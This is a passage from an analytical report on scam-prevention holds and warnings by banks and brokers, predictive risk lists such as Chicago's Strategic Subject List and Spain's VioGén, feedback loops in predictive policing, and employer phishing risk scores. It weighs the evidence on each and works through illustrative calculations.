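Singapore sends warnings on a much larger scale. Banks help identify customers who appear to be in the middle of a scam, and the police text them. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* reports over 32,800 alerts to more than 26,000 people, with more than S$267.5 million of "potential losses averted". That is about S$10,300 per person, compared with an average loss of about S$24,500 in scams reported that year. The police also carried out 1,266 joint interventions, to which they attribute another S$72.2 million, or about S$57,000 per intervention.

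The brief does not explain how the police calculated these amounts. An institution could count the payments it stopped, the money left in the victim's account, or a forecast of what the victim would have paid later. Counting the money left in the account would mean crediting a text message with saving the victim's entire balance.

Even the first method, which is the most cautious, tends to overstate the effect. Some of the payments were genuine. Some victims would have become suspicious anyway, and others will pay the scammer later through another bank. If someone tries the same payment three times, a careless count includes it three times. Leaving repeats aside, the true saving is roughly:

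value stopped × share that were scams × share that would have gone ahead × share that never reached the scammer by another route

Suppose a bank stops payments worth £10 million, of which 30%, or £3 million, was going to scammers. If 80% of that £3 million would otherwise have gone through, and 60% of the resulting £2.4 million never reaches the scammers, the bank has prevented £1.44 million in losses, about a seventh of the amount it stopped. These percentages are invented, but a bank that reports the full £10 million as losses prevented is assuming that all three are 100%.

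The count can also be too low. If an alert persuades a romance scam victim that the partner isn't real, it prevents every later payment as well as the one that triggered it. A forecast would include those payments, but it would need a good estimate of how long such scams usually last.

Reported scam cases in Singapore fell by 27.6% in 2025 and losses by 17.9%, which is consistent with the alerts working. However, the police were also recovering money, restricting the accounts of people who launder scam proceeds, and promoting an anti-scam app and helpline, so the fall does not show how much the alerts contributed.

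A better estimate would come from comparing customers who score just above the cut-off for an alert with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly identical except that only one gets the text. The police could then add up what each group lost to scammers through any bank over the next six months.

### Questions from staff

Bank staff can ask who the payee is, how the customer met them and whether anyone has told the customer what to say. The last question matters because scammers often coach victims to lie to the bank. In a branch, staff may also notice that a customer is frightened or stays on the phone throughout.

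The best-known evidence on training staff to do this comes from BankSafe, a programme that AARP offers to American banks and credit unions. Researchers at Virginia Tech evaluated it in a six-month pilot with nearly 2,000 frontline employees. Trained employees saved 16 times as much money from suspected exploitation as untrained ones.

The ratio is probably too high as an estimate of how much theft the training prevents. The figure for money saved relies on staff recognising and reporting cases, and the training teaches them to do both. If two cashiers each talk a customer out of a $5,000 transfer but only the trained one fills in a form, the study would show a $5,000 benefit from training, even though both cashiers saved the same amount. The ratio can also be large when the untrained group reports very little. Comparing total losses among the customers of trained and untrained branches would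 be fairer.

### Calling a trusted contact

Customers who are being deceived may listen to a son or a friend but not to a bank. American brokers must make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact when someone opens an ordinary account. The rule comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that regulates brokers and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The contact has no power over the account and cannot stop a payment.

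Many customers have not named a trusted contact. In a 2024 survey cited in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), 42% of investors said they had authorised one, up from 38% in 2021, and 53% said they had not. Among those without one, 81% did not recall a firm asking them, and 49% were willing to name somebody. If firms persuaded all the willing investors, the share with a trusted contact would rise to about 68%. FINRA wants to let firms use the more familiar term "emergency contact" and apply one name to all of a customer's accounts.

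These figures measure only take-up. To prevent a loss, the firm has to notice the scam and reach the contact, and the contact has to change the customer's mind. Mr S's daughter in Jersey had worked out what was happening before HSBC did, but her father still denied it. The contact may also be the person taking the money, so brokers need not notify a contact they reasonably suspect. Isolated people, whom some research links to a higher risk of fraud, may have nobody to name.

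### How long an American broker can hold a payment

FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*, in force since 2018, lets brokers hold withdrawals and securities trades. A "specified adult" is anyone aged 65 or over, or any younger adult whom the firm reasonably believes to have an impairment that leaves them unable to protect their own interests. The firm must also reasonably believe that somebody has exploited the customer financially, is doing so, has tried to or will. The hold then proceeds in stages:

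1. The firm may hold the transaction for up to 15 business days. It must begin an internal review immediately. Within two business days it must give the reason to everyone authorised to use the account and to the trusted contact, except people it cannot reach or suspects of the exploitation.
2. If the review supports the suspicion, the firm may add 10 business days.
3. If the firm has also reported the matter to a state regulator, another competent agency or a court, it may add 30 more.

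A hold can therefore last up to 55 business days, or 11 weeks, unless an agency or court ends it earlier or extends it. Only specified categories of supervisory, compliance or legal staff can make the decision, and the firm must record who made it and why. The rule contains no appeal procedure, so a customer who objects has to convince the firm or persuade a regulator or court to intervene.

The rule allows firms to place holds but doesn't require them to. A firm that follows it gets a "safe harbor", which protects it from the charge that the delay broke certain other FINRA rules. Fitapelli, who deals with older investors after they have lost money, objects that making holds optional lets firms ignore obvious warning signs, and wants FINRA to replace "may" with "shall". Compulsory holds would reach more victims, but firms would probably also hold many more genuine payments, since they could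 get into trouble for missing a scam.

Firms can also hold payments under their account agreements, and the rule's time limits do not apply to those holds. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry trade association, supports a wider safe harbor but asked FINRA to state explicitly that firms may keep using their account agreements instead.

### Longer holds, and holds at any age

In August 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to approve two changes. As FINRA (2026) summarises them, a new Rule 2166 would let brokers delay a transaction by a customer of any age for up to 10 business days if they reasonably believed it involved fraud. The maximum hold for specified adults would rise from 55 business days to 145, or about seven months. FINRA's October agenda still listed the proposal as awaiting an SEC decision. The SEC generally has up to 240 days after publishing a filing to decide.

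FINRA calls the shorter delay a "speed bump". Scammers rush their victims and isolate them, so a pause gives the firm time to reach the customer without the scammer listening and explain how the suspected scam works. The January draft allowed a delay of five business days. According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026), firms and advocacy groups wanted longer, and FINRA agreed that 10 days would leave more time to investigate and perhaps meet the customer in person.

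The argument for the 145-day hold is that investigators are slow. When FINRA surveyed firms in 2020, 53% of firms had been unable to resolve at least one matter within 25 business days, and 59% said these slower matters took 51 to 100 business days on average. The association of American adult protective services, the agencies that investigate abuse of older and disabled people, told FINRA that financial cases can take more than a year.

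The firm could use each of the three new 30-day extensions only if it was still suspicious and had asked the authority for an update but received no reply. An innocent customer could therefore wait months longer because an agency had not replied. Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, another trade body, warned against "months-long freezes" for investors who have done nothing wrong. Yon (2026), writing as an individual investor in *Comments on Regulatory Notice 26-02 (Proposed Rule Revisions)*, feared "unjustified interference" under the guise of protection. NASAA (2026), which represents state securities regulators, supports the reforms but wants clearer guidance on what counts as a reasonable belief, and better notice to customers.

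The rule would include an existing safeguard that lets a firm restrict a whole account only if legitimate payments, such as regular bills, can still go through. Without that condition, suspicion about one transfer could leave someone unable to pay for electricity.

There is little evidence on how much money holds save. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 20-34* (2020) called its tools for protecting older investors "helpful and effective", but this was based on feedback from interested parties, with no comparison group. In its 2026 notice, FINRA proposes to nearly triple the maximum hold. It expects holds to prevent losses but does not estimate how much. It also lists drawbacks for customers, including missed investments, disrupted plans and lost autonomy, but says it is "unable to gauge their magnitude".

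### Banks, mutual funds and the United Kingdom

FINRA's rules cover brokers, so American banks depend on state law and their own contracts. Texas, for example, lets a bank hold a suspicious transaction by a customer who has a disability or is 65 or over. The hold lasts 10 business days, or longer if an authority asks for an extension. Other states have different rules, so a customer who moves to another state may get more protection, or more interference, from the same bank.

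A federal bill would let mutual funds, which pool investors' money, delay payouts. *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the House passed the Financial Exploitation Prevention Act by 414 votes to 2 in June 2026, and the Senate approved it unanimously on 18 November. A nearly identical bill passed the House 419 to 0 in 2023 but died in the Senate. Funds that opted in could delay paying out for 15 business days, plus 10 more if they confirmed exploitation, and a court or state regulator could allow longer. They would have to notify the SEC and ask investors to name a trusted contact. After the Senate vote, the bill still needed President Trump's signature, and it was not among the five bills in the White House's *Congressional Bills H.R. 2302, H.R. 2400, H.R. 5254, H.R. 7834* (2026), which he signed on 2 December.

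The United Kingdom chose a much shorter hold that can apply to any customer. British payment firms normally have to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations have let them wait until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the instruction. A firm can do this only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer and needs the time to contact the customer or a third party. It must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything they must do, unless telling them would be unlawful. It is also liable for any interest and charges the customer incurs because of the delay.

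| Rule | Who it covers | Maximum hold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US brokers, Rule 2165 | Aged 65 or over, or impaired | 55 business days | In force; FINRA proposes 145 |
| US brokers, Rule 2166 | Any adult | 10 business days | Proposed |
| US mutual funds, federal bill | Aged 65 or over, or impaired | 25 business days | Passed by Congress |
| Texas banks | Aged 65 or over, or disabled | 10 business days | In force |
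| UK payment firms | Anyone | Fourth business day after the instruction | In force |

The maximums leave out extensions by courts and other authorities.

Delaying a payment for a few days may be enough to stop a scam that depends on panic, such as a call from a fake police officer who says that thieves are emptying the account. A romance scammer who has been writing to the victim every evening for months can simply wait. In such cases, the delay is useful mostly because it gives the bank time to talk to the customer, and a bank that holds the payment without doing so may only postpone the loss.

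### Refusal

When a bank refuses a payment, the customer still has the money and may send it another way. The British customer whose investment payments were declined by two banks promised to do so. Only an authority with power over all of a person's accounts can prevent this. Singapore's police, for example, can order banks to restrict a suspected victim's transactions.

A wrong refusal can also be hard to overturn. The man whose donation Ulster Bank wrongly refused still lost his complaint. The ombudsman judges the bank's actions by what it knew at the time, so a customer can lose even after proving that the payment was genuine.

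### When is a hold worth it?

Suppose a payment has probability *p* of being a scam. If it is one, the customer stands to lose *L*, and a hold saves a fraction *e* of that on average. If the payment is genuine, the hold costs the customer *C*. Holding is worthwhile when the expected saving exceeds the expected cost:

*p* × *e* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Rearranging gives the lowest probability that justifies a hold:

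*p* > *C* / (*C* + *eL*)

Suppose holding a £20,000 scam payment saves £10,000 on average. If delaying a genuine payment costs the customer £200, the bank should hold the payment when the probability of a scam is above 200 / 10,200, or about 2%, even though about 49 out of 50 payments at that threshold would be genuine. If the delay costs £2,000, the threshold rises to 2,000 / 12,000, or about 17%.

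Some of *C* is easy to measure in money. The wait cost Antonio NZ$5,000, and a house-buyer whose deposit arrives late may lose the house. The rest is the value to customers of spending their own money without having to convince a stranger that they haven't been fooled. This value doesn't appear on any statement, and a bank that leaves it out of *C* is treating it as zero.

That value can decide whether a payment should be held. In the earlier example, a vulnerability score raised the probability that a transfer was a scam from 2% to about 20%. With the same £20,000 payment and a hold that saves half the money, the hold is worthwhile only if *C* is below £2,500. If the practical cost of waiting is £200, someone who values the customer's freedom to make this payment at £1,000 should favour the hold, and someone who values it at £3,000 should oppose it, even if they agree completely about the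 model and its error rates.

The formula compares a hold with doing nothing, but the bank could also send a warning or telephone. A heavier response is worth choosing over a lighter one only for the extra money it saves. To find that threshold, replace *C* with the difference between the two costs, and *e* with the difference between the two fractions saved. The next table uses invented costs and effects for a £20,000 payment:

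| Response | Cost if genuine | Share of loss saved | Better than nothing above | Better than the row above it from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | £1 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Telephone call | £20 | 25% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Hold | £200 | 50% | 2% | 3.5% |
| Refusal | £2,000 | 60% | 14% | 47% |

When a payment has a 20% chance of being a scam, refusing it is better than doing nothing, but holding it is better still. Refusal becomes the best choice only when the chance reaches about 50%, because refusing saves little more than holding and costs ten times as much when the payment is genuine. If a study found that calls worked nearly as well as holds, the threshold for holding would also rise.

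A vulnerability score on its own rarely justifies a hold. At the middle cut-off in the earlier example, 5.7% of flagged customers would fall victim within a year. If a flagged customer makes 50 payments in that time and a scam would involve only one of them, the average payment has about a 0.1% chance of being the scam, which is well below the 2% threshold. By the figures in the table, that barely justifies a warning.

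A British bank also has a reason to choose a threshold that holds more payments than the formula recommends. It may have to reimburse a scam victim, so it stands to lose much of *L* itself, while the customer bears most of *C*. Making the bank pay interest and charges caused by a delay corrects this only in part, because the customer still isn't compensated for the time he spends arguing with the bank.

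## What have police lists of likely victims achieved?

Police lists of likely victims have been tested more rigorously than bank holds, for which the evidence of protection is mostly feedback from interested parties. Researchers have compared people on a list with similar people left off it, and have run a randomised trial of help for people at high risk. Most of this work comes from Chicago.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

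On 26 March 2013, the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders the names of 426 people whom it considered to be at especially high risk of gun violence. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood's *Predictions put into practice* (2016) explains how the first version of this Strategic Subject List worked. A model from the Illinois Institute of Technology estimated one thing, the chance that a person would be murdered, from two inputs:

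- how many people the police had arrested alongside that person who later became homicide victims;
- how many later homicide victims were one step further away, meaning that the police had arrested them alongside one of the person's own co-arrestees.

The model counted links from the previous five years and gave recent ones more weight. Each extra link raised the estimated risk by more than the last, which is probably why the formula gave some people with many links a risk thousands of times higher than the general public's. The institute therefore capped the figure at "500+".

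The list began as a vulnerability score in the strict sense, since the model did not estimate whether anyone would fire a gun. Each district was supposed to receive the names of its 20 highest scorers and everyone who scored 500 or more, but headquarters staff changed some of the names based on their own intelligence.

Commanders got almost no instructions about how to use the list. The researchers interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and watched 48 presentations at police management meetings. Nobody mentioned the list in 69% of the presentations. Most districts told officers to visit the people on it, or to make contact if they happened to notice them. Some of the little guidance from senior officers was about how to detain listed people for longer. Only one district had its commander's office and a local non-profit visit people to warn them, or their families, that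 they were at risk of being murdered.

### Did the list protect anyone?

Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, could not run a randomised trial because the police would not select names at random. But some people with high scores were not on the list, which gave the researchers a comparison group. They took 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim and weighted them to resemble the listed people in age, arrests and earlier contact with the police. After weighting, the comparison group carried about as much information as 273 people. The listed people still had somewhat higher risk scores, so the researchers adjusted for that too.

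Over the following year, being on the list made no detectable difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed. The best estimate was a 20% reduction in the odds of being shot, but the margin of error ran from about a 63% reduction to a 75% increase. The study was too small to rule out a benefit or a harm. Across the city, homicides fell by about four a month after the list came out. When the researchers reran the analysis with false start dates up to six months earlier, they found similar falls, so the list probably wasn't the cause.

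The one clear difference was that people on the list were 2.88 times as likely as a matched comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. The estimate is based on nine arrests among listed people and five in that group, and it was one of five outcomes the researchers tested, so the true effect could be much smaller.

Saunders and colleagues found little sign that the list had made people more violent. Listed people did have more contact with the police, but this extra contact did not account for the arrests. The police department's simpler explanation was that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, the list may have helped to solve some shootings by giving detectives the names of people whom a model had picked out as likely to be murdered.

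Only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year were on the list, so even a very good response could not have prevented many murders.

### How likely victims became suspects

Later versions of the model predicted whether someone would be the victim or the offender in a shooting within 18 months, either of which counted as being a "party to violence". The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists the inputs, which included how often a person had been shot or assaulted, their age at their latest arrest, and their arrests for violence and for carrying weapons illegally. A young man who had been shot twice and another with two weapons arrests might both get high scores, and an officer could not tell from the scores alone which of them needed protection.

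A press analysis that the AI Incident Database reposted found that having been shot or assaulted predicted future gun violence far better than an arrest for possessing a weapon did.

However, the police could score only people they had arrested, because victims had no identification number in the department's records. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score. They could include someone arrested for speeding but not a gunshot victim with no arrests.

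The department used the scores to help choose whom to visit and connect with social services. But under a police order, these people could face harsher charges if officers arrested them again. District commanders could also use the score as one of ten criteria for a programme that aimed to convict and imprison repeat offenders. From March 2015, officers mentioned scores in arrest reports, which other agencies could read. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, objected that people on the list faced longer prison terms and armed officers at their door.

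The police also misunderstood who had scores. One commander told the inspector general that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but the department's data identified 16% as gang members. The scores went out of date because nobody updated them between August 2016 and January 2019.

The RAND evaluation changed little at the time. When it came out, the police said they had already moved from version 1 to version 5, and nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5. The department shut down the programme on 1 November 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants to develop the models.

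The main problem was that police officers have little to offer a likely victim apart from a warning, though they can do a great deal about a suspect. Better predictions would not have solved this. Without a separate service for victims, officers used the list for the work they already did.

### Predicting who will be shot

In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) used Chicago police data to predict only whether a person would be shot in the next 18 months. They wanted social services, rather than the police, to use the results.

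The researchers built their model from 20 years of records covering 643,975 people. It used 1,411 facts about each person, including arrests, past victimisation and the histories of people involved in the same incidents. They trained it on earlier periods and tested it on 327,181 people in a later one, so it had to predict later events from earlier data. The table compares the results with the first Strategic Subject List.

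| List | Outcome predicted | People flagged | Victims among them | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Subject List, 2013 | Murdered within 12 months | 426 | 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Heller and colleagues, top 500 | Shot within 18 months | 500 | 83 | 16.6% | 2.0% |
| Heller and colleagues, top 4,244 | Shot within 18 months | 4,244 | 486 | 11.5% | 11.5% |

The comparison puts the older list at a disadvantage, because murders are much rarer than shootings. Its precision was probably about 5% over the year if we also count people who were shot and survived. But the newer model did well even apart from this comparison. The 500 people with the highest scores were 106 times as likely to be shot as the average Chicagoan.

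A simple linear formula with ten inputs achieved much of this accuracy. The 4,244 people it ranked highest included 419 victims, compared with 486 for the full model.

Five out of six people in the top 500 were not shot, so whether the score is useful depends on the cost of helping each person. Heller and colleagues put the social cost of a gunshot injury at about $2.3 million. If a programme halved the risk, it would be worth spending up to 16.6% × 50% × $2.3 million, or about $190,900, on each person. In the earlier example of a bank's vulnerability score, the equivalent limit was £130 a customer. The Chicago model has higher precision, but most of the difference arises because being shot is so much worse than losing £2,300.

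### Why predict victims instead of arrests?

The researchers avoided predicting arrests because an arrest depends partly on what the police choose to do. In the early 2010s, Chicago police made an arrest in under half of homicides and fewer than 10% of non-fatal shootings. If they investigated Black suspects more readily than others, a model trained on those arrests would overestimate how many Black people shoot someone. Nobody could measure the error, because most of the shooters remain unknown.

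Records of who has been shot are much more complete. Illinois requires healthcare providers to report gunshot injuries to the police, and in surveys of prisoners, almost all of those who had been shot said they sought medical care. The records therefore tend to include victims whether or not officers were patrolling nearby.

Heller and colleagues checked whether the predictions were right on average for each racial group. For Black people, the predicted and actual rates of being shot matched closely, even at the highest levels of risk. The model somewhat overestimated the risk for Hispanic people with high scores. Leaving race out of the inputs made almost no difference.

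This is good evidence that a model can use biased inputs without exaggerating a group's average risk, if the outcome is well recorded. It does not show that the model ranks individuals fairly. If officers make more needless arrests in one Black neighbourhood than in another, the model may rank residents of the first too high and residents of the second too low, and the errors will cancel out in the group's average.

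The model also could not score a third of shooting victims, because they had too little recent contact with the police. It could score 78% of the Black men who were shot, but half or fewer of the victims in other groups. If a programme served the 4,244 people with the highest scores, nearly all of them would be Black men and almost none would be women.

The researchers argue against giving such predictions to the police. The model does not estimate who will shoot someone, and most of the people it flags will not be shot either. Offering a job to someone who didn't need protection wastes money, but stopping and searching him does him harm. (The European Union now bans some predictions of who will commit a crime.)

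### A randomised trial of jobs and therapy

The Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI Chicago) tested whether help of this sort prevents violence. Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2023) report the results for 2,456 men in *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*. Between August 2017 and March 2020, they randomly assigned about half of the men to an offer of 18 months' paid work. The offer also included cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice the automatic thoughts that lead them into fights and to practise other responses. The other men were the control group and could use any other services they found.

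An algorithm picked some of the men in the trial from police records, outreach workers recommended others, and a third group were leaving jail or prison. The algorithm was closely related to the one that Heller and colleagues later tested, but it predicted whether a man would either be a victim of violent gun crime or be arrested for it. Chicago's police had combined victimisation and arrest in much the same way in their later lists. In the trial, the scores led to an offer from a community organisation that the men could refuse, and the organisers gave the police no information about the men.

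The trial did reach people in danger. Before it began, 35% of the men had been shot. Over the next 20 months, there were 11 shootings and homicides for every 100 men in the control group, which is 52 times the rate for the average Chicagoan.

Of the men who received an offer, 55% started the programme. The researchers had chosen a single primary outcome in advance, an index that combined three measures of serious violence. It showed no detectable change (p = 0.26). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the programme had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. The parts of the index moved in different directions among the men who took part:

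| Measure | Estimated change | p-value after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests for shootings and homicides | Down 65% | 0.13 |
| Being shot or killed | Down 12% | 0.8 |
| Arrests for other serious violence | Up 11% | 0.7 |

The adjustment accounts for the greater likelihood of getting an impressive result by chance when three measures are tested. Without it, the fall in shooting and homicide arrests has a p-value of 0.05. *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?* (Grewal, Kang and colleagues, 2025) states without qualification that the programme reduced these arrests. That is a little too confident given the adjusted figure, although a real fall seems more likely than not. The evidence is weaker for the original purpose of protecting likely victims, because the estimated fall in men being shot was small and very uncertain.

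The economic case looks better. READI cost about $52,000 per participant, and Bhatt and colleagues estimate that it saved society between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant (p = 0.03 for the lower figure). Most of the estimated savings come from the fall in arrests for shootings and homicides, which are very costly crimes, so the estimate depends on that fall being real.

### Who benefited?

The results differed sharply according to how the men had come to the trial.

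| Route | Average predicted risk | Started the programme | Effect on participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 14% | 37% | No significant change |
| Outreach workers | 9% | 78% | Shooting and homicide arrests down 79%; being shot or killed down 43% |
| Leaving jail or prison | In between | 60% | No significant change |

After adjustment, the fall in arrests among people referred to outreach is still statistically significant (p = 0.03), while the fall in shootings and killings is close to significant (p = 0.08).

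Outreach workers chose men to whom the algorithm gave lower risk scores, yet in the control group those men were involved in gun violence about as often as the men the algorithm picked. The workers evidently knew things missing from police records, such as who was in a current dispute. They also tended to recommend men who seemed ready to join. The men the algorithm picked were often hard to find, and some distrusted the stranger who came to them with an offer. Grewal and colleagues interviewed 99 current and former participants in 2022 and heard that many had been deeply suspicious of anyone outside their immediate circle.

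However, human judgement alone did not explain the benefit, because violence fell only among the quarter of outreach referrals whom the algorithm also placed in the top half for risk. Perhaps these men had the most to gain and also trusted the person who invited them. Bhatt and colleagues treat this pattern as exploratory because the subgroups are small. The result for the algorithm's own referrals is also uncertain, because so few of them took part that the trial could have missed a substantial benefit.

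A bank could face the same difficulty, because some of the customers with the highest vulnerability scores may be the least willing to listen. To find out which customers it can help, the bank would need to record who made each call and whether the customer changed their mind afterward.

### Spain's system for victims of partner violence

A list like Chicago's would miss most women in danger from a partner. Spain has a separate system for them, VioGén, which the Interior Ministry launched in 2007. When a woman reports abuse, police ask her a series of questions and enter her answers into software that assigns a risk level. Until recently, the levels ran from "no risk" to "extreme". According to the Spanish Ministry of the Interior's *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence*, each level is linked to particular protection measures and police checks, and officers reassess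 the risk periodically.

VioGén avoids several of the problems in Chicago. The police usually already know the woman as a victim, the likely attacker is a known person, and a high score brings her more protection. A score that is too high mainly wastes police time, but she may lose protection she needs if the score is too low.

Most of the criticism has been about this second error. A *New York Times* investigation found that police relied heavily on the software and rarely challenged its assessments (reported in Spain in English, 2025). Some women it rated at low or no risk were abused again, and dozens were killed.

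Those deaths show that a low rating didn't guarantee safety, but they don't show how well the system ranks women by risk. Suppose that 90,000 women have a low rating and one in 10,000 of them is killed, while 10,000 have a high rating and one in 2,000 of them is killed. Nine women with low ratings will die and five with high ratings, even though the women rated high face five times the risk. A fair audit would compare rates of further violence at each level. It would also have to account for the effect of protection, because if guarding high-risk women works, fewer of them will be harmed and their ratings will look too high.

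The finding that officers rarely overrode the software is worrying whatever the error rate, because a questionnaire can't ask about everything. An officer who hears something alarming in the interview needs to act on it.

Spain has since replaced the system with VioGén 2, which came into use in October 2024, and new police procedures, Protocol 2025, took effect on 1 July 2025 (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, 2025). The new version adds risk indicators, recalibrates the algorithms and no longer rates anyone as "no risk". The Interior Ministry called this a scheduled update, although The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) notes that it followed questions about the system's effectiveness.

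Dropping the "no risk" label at least stops the police from telling a woman who has just reported violence that she is in no danger. The change will protect her only if the police also do more for her, and they have many cases to cover. They were monitoring 101,962 in 2024, up 22% in a year, according to El Periódico de Ceuta.

The legal scholar Morondo Taramundi, who assessed VioGén's place in Spanish law in 2025, distinguishes the logic of preventing violence from the logic of protecting victims. The two can conflict when officers are scarce. A force that wants to prevent as many assaults as possible should concentrate on the women with the highest scores. But if every victim has a right to protection, a woman with a low score can object that the police are using a ranking to decide whether to honour that right.

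### How feedback loops work

VioGén's records usually start with a victim. Many other police records start with an officer deciding where to look, and a model trained on them can reinforce its own predictions. Suppose that two neighbourhoods have the same amount of drug dealing:

1. The police have patrolled the first more heavily in the past, so they have recorded 60 offences there and 40 in the second.
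2. A model trained on these records predicts more crime in the first neighbourhood, and the police send all their patrols there.
3. The patrols find another 100 offences. They find none in the second neighbourhood, because nobody is looking.
4. The totals are now 160 and 40, so the model predicts an even bigger difference. After another year they are 260 and 40.

The police could instead divide their patrols 60 to 40, in line with the records. New discoveries would then also tend to split 60 to 40, so the original error would persist but not grow.

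Kristian Lum and William Isaac made the best-known version of this criticism in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They ran a published crime-prediction algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. Officers following its predictions would have gone mainly to poor and largely non-white areas where the police already made many drug arrests, although estimates based on a health survey suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city.

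In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues modelled predictive policing as an urn of red and blue balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. The police draw a ball to decide where to patrol, put it back, and add another of the same colour if they find a crime. If crime is even slightly more common in the red neighbourhood, the urn gradually fills with red balls until almost every patrol goes there. Including crimes that residents report weakens this feedback loop but does not remove it. The researchers propose giving each discovery less weight the more often the police visit the area.

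Predicting who will be shot is less exposed to this problem, since hospitals report victims wherever they live.

### Could the same thing happen with fraud?

A bank that monitors one group of customers more closely will probably find more scams against that group. If it trains its next model on those cases, the group's scores will rise and the bank will monitor it even more closely.

Unlike drug dealing, though, a scam has a victim who may report it. Let *r* be the share of scams that victims report without prompting, and *m* the share of the remaining scams that the bank discovers through monitoring. Then:

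share of scams recorded = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *m*

Suppose scammers deceive 1,000 customers in each of two equally large groups, and half of the victims in each group report it. If the bank monitors only the first group and discovers 40% of the unreported scams there, it will record 700 scams in the first group and 500 in the second. The first group will look 40% riskier, even though the true risks are equal.

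The error has a limit. Even if the bank discovered every scam in the first group and only the reported ones in the second, it would record 1,000 against 500. If victims report a share *r* of scams, monitoring can make one of two equally risky groups look at most 1/*r* times as risky as the other. In the PSR's survey, 56% of British victims had told their bank, which would put the limit at about 1.8. If only 10% reported, it would be 10. The possible error is therefore largest for scams that victims hide or never recognise, including many romance scams.

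That limit holds only if every scam in the records is real. Ulster Bank refused a customer's £10,000 donation to charity because it believed it was stopping a scam. If a bank records such a payment as a prevented scam, it adds a false victim to its data, and the customer's denials won't necessarily correct the record because real victims also deny being scammed. The more payments the bank blocks in a group, the more false victims it will add. NICE Actimize's vulnerability score counts attempted scams on a customer's account, so such a mistake could also make the bank more suspicious of that customer's next payment.

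The loop can also have the opposite effect, making the protected group look safe, because blocked scams go uncounted unless the bank records attempts too. But a bank that records attempts also counts its own false alarms. It could reduce both errors by recording how each case was discovered and counting an attempt only when it is independently confirmed, for example by a report from another victim who paid the same account.

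The bank could also monitor a small random sample of customers equally closely, whatever their scores. If one group still suffered more confirmed scams in that sample, closer monitoring of that group could not explain the difference.

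## Can a vulnerability score be used against the person scored?

Chicago's police used a list of likely murder victims to look for suspects, although the model behind it did not predict who would commit a shooting. Employers, fraudsters and banks can also have reasons to use a vulnerability score that have little to do with helping the person scored.

### Employers that score their staff

Phishing is an attempt to trick someone, usually by email, into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. When someone falls for it at work, the employer bears most of the damage. Many employers therefore send staff simulated phishing emails and buy software that turns the results into a score for each person.

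A patent by Sites, Davis and DeCola for KnowBe4, an American security-training company, describes a score with up to four parts: how often attackers target the employee, how likely the employee is to respond, how much harm would follow, and the employee's job. Another vendor, PhishingBox, publishes its weights:

risk score = (40% phishing simulations + 40% training + 20% security signals) × job multiplier

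The training part includes whether the employee finishes courses on time, and the security signals include leaked data. Suppose a receptionist and a finance director both get 50 out of 100 for simulations, 20 for training and 30 for security signals, which gives each a weighted total of 34. If the multiplier is 1 for the receptionist and 1.5 for the director, the director scores 51, although the two are equally easy to deceive. The higher score is sensible if the employer wants to know where a successful attack would do the most damage. But a manager who reads it as a measure of carelessness will misjudge the director.

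Employees cannot change some of the inputs to their scores. Proofpoint, another vendor, factors in how heavily attackers target a person. Sophos raises an account's score if the employee's department, job title or city belongs to a higher-risk group. *Personal Risk Score Overview*, in which Liberty Resources reproduces an older KnowBe4 guide for its staff, says they cannot change the risk attached to their job function. KnowBe4 has since dropped job title from its score because it is a "static, non-remediable attribute". The score now uses 316 indicators, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), so an employee may still struggle to work out why it rose.

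The employer then has to decide how to respond to a high score. Proofpoint's *Introducing Human Risk Explorer* describes software that lets security teams identify groups such as "Clickers" and "Very Attacked People". The software may recommend training, tighter controls on the data a person can use, or further investigation.

### What phishing training achieves

Training is the mildest of these responses, but it does little. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an eight-month experiment on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. The hospital system had randomly divided its staff into five groups, and each employee received one simulated phishing email a month. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked on the link saw a training page, which was either general or about that email, and either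 plain text or interactive. In the fifth, anyone who clicked saw only an error message.

On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained one. The compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference. Employees who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were more than a year out of date. These results cast doubt on the 40% weight that PhishingBox's formula gives to training.

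The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees formally completed fewer than 24% of them. Those who completed the interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

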